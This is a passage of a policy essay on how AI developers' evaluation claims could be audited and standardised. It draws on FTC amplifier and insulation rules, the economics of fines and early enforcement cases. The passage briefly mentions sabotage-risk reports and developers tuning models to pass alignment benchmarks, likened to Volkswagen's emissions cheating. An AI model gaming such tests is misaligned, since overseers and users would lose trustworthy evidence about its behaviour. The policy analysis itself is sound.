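Other people now have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day, asking for a confidential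 copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, because Anthropic's argument about what competitors would learn from publication doesn't explain why a committee that keeps the report confidential should not see it.

METR has handled redactions better in smaller reviews. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. A law that permits redactions could require every auditor to do the same.

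OpenAI has made a more limited commitment, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Who should pay the auditor?

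An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to keep it happy. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that assigned auditors by lottery to a random group of plants, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the experimental group were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and their plants then polluted less.

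The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered compared with the rechecks. But a regulator could adopt all the changes together for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign auditors and occasionally send another team to repeat their work.

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest. It says it is funded by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, including for its research. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's funding policy is not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant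 with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff and only has access that Anthropic can revoke.

The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can revoke the evaluators' access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Evaluators who know that a harsh report could end their access have a reason to soften it, even if nobody mentions the possibility. METR's November reports were fairly critical of Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR has not softened them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

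Donations also could not pay for audits of every AI product. Donors will probably keep supporting studies of catastrophic risk, but few will want to fund an audit of a summarising tool used in forty hospitals.

### Watts and R-values

Auditors also need specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but claims about hospital software are not standardised or easy to verify either. Two rules from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show how a government can standardise a claim.

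In the early 1970s, stereo manufacturers could advertise almost any power figure they liked. An amplifier that delivered a continuous 50 watts to each of two 8-ohm speakers could be advertised at 400 watts, eight times that figure, through a series of defensible steps. The peak power of a steady tone is twice its average, so the manufacturer could claim 100 watts per speaker. Power equals voltage squared divided by resistance, so if the amplifier could hold the same voltage with 4-ohm speakers, the figure doubled to 200. Adding the two channels gave 400.

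The FTC's 1974 amplifier rule required sellers who advertised the power of home audio equipment to measure continuous power per channel and disclose the speaker resistance, frequency range and maximum distortion. Sellers could still choose some of the test conditions as long as they stated them. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to standardize those conditions too, because figures measured under different conditions were hard to compare. Fifty years of disclosure had not solved that problem, probably because few shoppers know how the allowed distortion affects the power rating.

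The FTC's insulation rule dates from 1979, when high energy prices had created a boom in home insulation and in exaggerated claims about it. Insulation's R-value is its resistance to heat flow. Doubling it halves the heat that passes through the material, but a homeowner can't see the difference. The rule names the acceptable laboratory tests and sets a standard temperature for them. It also requires manufacturers to account for materials that settle or lose performance with age. Manufacturers must print the R-value on their packages whether or not they advertise it.

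There seems to be no good before-and-after study of either rule's effect on exaggerated claims. The FTC's reviews of the rules rely heavily on comments from industry and the public, which have generally favoured keeping them. These comments are weak evidence that the rules work, since established manufacturers benefit from a rule that restrains less scrupulous rivals. Car amplifiers, which the power rule does not cover, have long had a reputation for absurd ratings, but the comparison is rough because they also attract a different kind of buyer.

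Companies and regulators can still dispute the method when a standard test exists. In 2016 the FTC sued Innovative Designs over the R-values (a measure of insulation) it claimed for a thin house wrap. The two sides disagreed about how to test the product, the judge excluded the FTC expert's testimony, and the agency lost.

### Why a fixed AI test goes stale

The FTC can keep the same basic insulation test for decades because heat flows through insulation as it did in 1979, but AI benchmarks last only months. OpenAI's official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 70.3% in November, or 100% with the adapted harness. A federal agency that started writing a rule around that benchmark in July would still have been drafting it when scores reached the maximum.

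Companies also design products to do well on tests that matter commercially, as carmakers have done. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new European cars' real fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, as manufacturers learned to exploit the laboratory test. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI developer could similarly tune a model on examples that resemble the official questions. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

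A rule can avoid some of this by specifying how to count errors instead of which questions to ask. For summarising tools, a regulator could require companies to report the share of summaries with at least one false statement, as judged by two independent doctors, on a new random sample of records each year that the company would not know in advance. The definition could stay the same for years, but a company could still tune its tool to avoid false statements while ignoring omissions, which would not count.

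General-purpose models are harder to cover with a standard test, because no single task represents what people do with them. A lighter rule would require developers to report results from one common setup alongside results from their own. ARC Prize already publishes both for its benchmark, and Regulation G sets a similar requirement for companies' profit figures.

Unlike a compulsory standard test, this lighter duty lets a developer demonstrate a real improvement that the common setup misses, such as better memory. An outdated common setup also does less harm, because readers still have the other figure. But the two figures can confuse people who do not know which is closer to their own use. The duty also works only where a common setup exists, so someone has to build and maintain one. A government could name an outside body to do so and let it revise the setup each year without a new regulation.

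### The arithmetic of a fine

Economists often model punishment as a price, following Gary Becker's 1968 work. If a company has a probability *p* of getting caught and would then pay a fine *F*, its expected cost is *p* × *F*. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, that is $100,000. The company can expect to profit from a misleading claim if the claim earns more than the expected cost.

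Suppose the summarising company wins five extra hospital contracts because of its flattering error rate, each worth $200,000 in profit. It gains $1 million, while a 10% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. To remove the incentive, the state would have to raise the fine to at least $10 million or make detection certain. If the company were a leading AI developer and the claim earned it $50 million, a single $1 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

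The simple model leaves out several things:

- **Other losses.** Legal fees, lost customers and embarrassed executives may cost more than the fine. If getting caught also cost the company $4 million in business, its expected cost would be $500,000.
- **Counting violations.** A penalty of $10,000 for each violation comes to $2 million if a court counts 200 separate advertisements.
- **Mistakes.** Suppose regulators catch 10% of misleading claims but also wrongly fine 4% of honest ones. A company that decides to mislead then adds only 6 percentage points to its risk of a fine, worth $60,000. Vague rules probably increase such mistakes.

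Disclosing the method helps here mainly by raising *p*, the chance of detection. If a published definition let rivals and hospital statisticians spot problems, and *p* rose from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of the $1 million fine would rise from $100,000 to $400,000 without any change in the law. This benefit is lost if the penalty for omitting the statement is too small. A company that faces a certain $20,000 fine for publishing no method, and an expected $100,000 for publishing a false one, will save money by publishing nothing. The simplest remedy is to bar the company from using the figure until the method is public.

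The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than the American laws. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so even a 10% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €60 million. But a high maximum deters companies only if they think the regulator might impose something close to it. The FDA can fine clinical researchers who miss their reporting deadlines, but it has apparently never done so, and researchers have often missed them.

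### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no company seems to have paid a public fine under an AI transparency law for a missing or misleading account of its evaluations. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

SB 53 has led to at least one complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group argued that the company's published framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

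The group behind the complaint could compare OpenAI's promise with its release without seeing any private documents, because the method was published. OpenAI's reply shows why commitments need to be precise, since a company can later choose how to interpret an ambiguous one. The group could not itself sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how securely the company tested experimental models, but the suit relies mainly on older law, so it is not evidence that disclosure laws are being enforced. The state's unfair-competition statute allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting every Californian who saw a misleading statement could push the total far above SB 53's $1 million, while counting only the statements themselves might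 make it trivial. The case may eventually clarify what duties a developer has to the public when it describes its own testing.

Ordinary deception cases have so far brought in small sums. DoNotPay, the seller of a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000, for example. Orders restricting future claims probably matter more to such companies than the money.

### How developers might avoid the duty

A supplier can most easily avoid explaining a figure by not publishing it. The FTC's amplifier rule leaves this option open because it applies only if the seller makes a power claim, whereas its insulation rule requires a figure on the package regardless. For hospital software, a regulator could follow the insulation rule and require one core error rate from every supplier. That would stop suppliers from withholding it, but would also invite a stronger free-speech challenge than a duty triggered by advertising.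 For a general-purpose chatbot, the amplifier rule is the better model because nobody agrees on the core figure. Some loss of published figures may then be acceptable, particularly if the worst ones disappear first.

A company might also quote its figures only in private sales meetings, so a rule should cover statements to prospective customers as well as public advertising, and let those customers keep a copy of the method.

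Other companies will replace numbers with adjectives. "Industry-leading accuracy" contains no metric, so it would not trigger a duty like the one in Texas, and courts often treat vague boasts as puffery, which no reasonable buyer relies on. The best answer is to base the duty on what a claim implies. "More accurate than doctors" implies a comparison that someone could test, so the company should have to hold the evidence and publish the method. "A tool doctors love" probably should not trigger the duty. The boundary will be disputed, but regulators already draw similar ones when they decide which advertising claims need evidence.

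A company could respond more subtly by choosing a test that sounds impressive when described. The summarising company could report that twelve senior doctors checked 10,000 summaries, and state in the correct field that the records came from routine appointments and were under one page long. It would have hidden nothing, and a busy buyer might be more impressed than before. More disclosure won't solve this. A common test setup would help, because the company would also have to publish its result on ordinary records. Letting an outsider draw the test records at random from the hospitals where the company sells the product would help too. An auditor could also catch the problem, but only if the rule required the auditor to check whether the test suited the claim as well as whether the description was true.

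### When the government hides its method

Governments that test AI can be as secretive as the companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. Critics, including the advocacy group Protect Democracy, said the agencies had revealed very little about how they test the models' safety. One allegation was that the framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

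The allegations of corruption are unproven, but a secret test is a problem even if the officials who run it are honest. If the government delays one company's model and approves another's, outsiders can't tell whether both faced the same test. A developer that passes can also advertise the approval, and its customers won't know what test the model passed.

Officials have the same good reasons as developers to keep test questions and dangerous details private. The government could still publish which risks it tests for, how it scores the results, how many attempts it makes and who decides what counts as a pass. If even that is too sensitive, a congressional committee or an inspector general could review the method in private and publish an opinion. If the government demands methods from developers while withholding its own, it gives them an easy excuse to resist.
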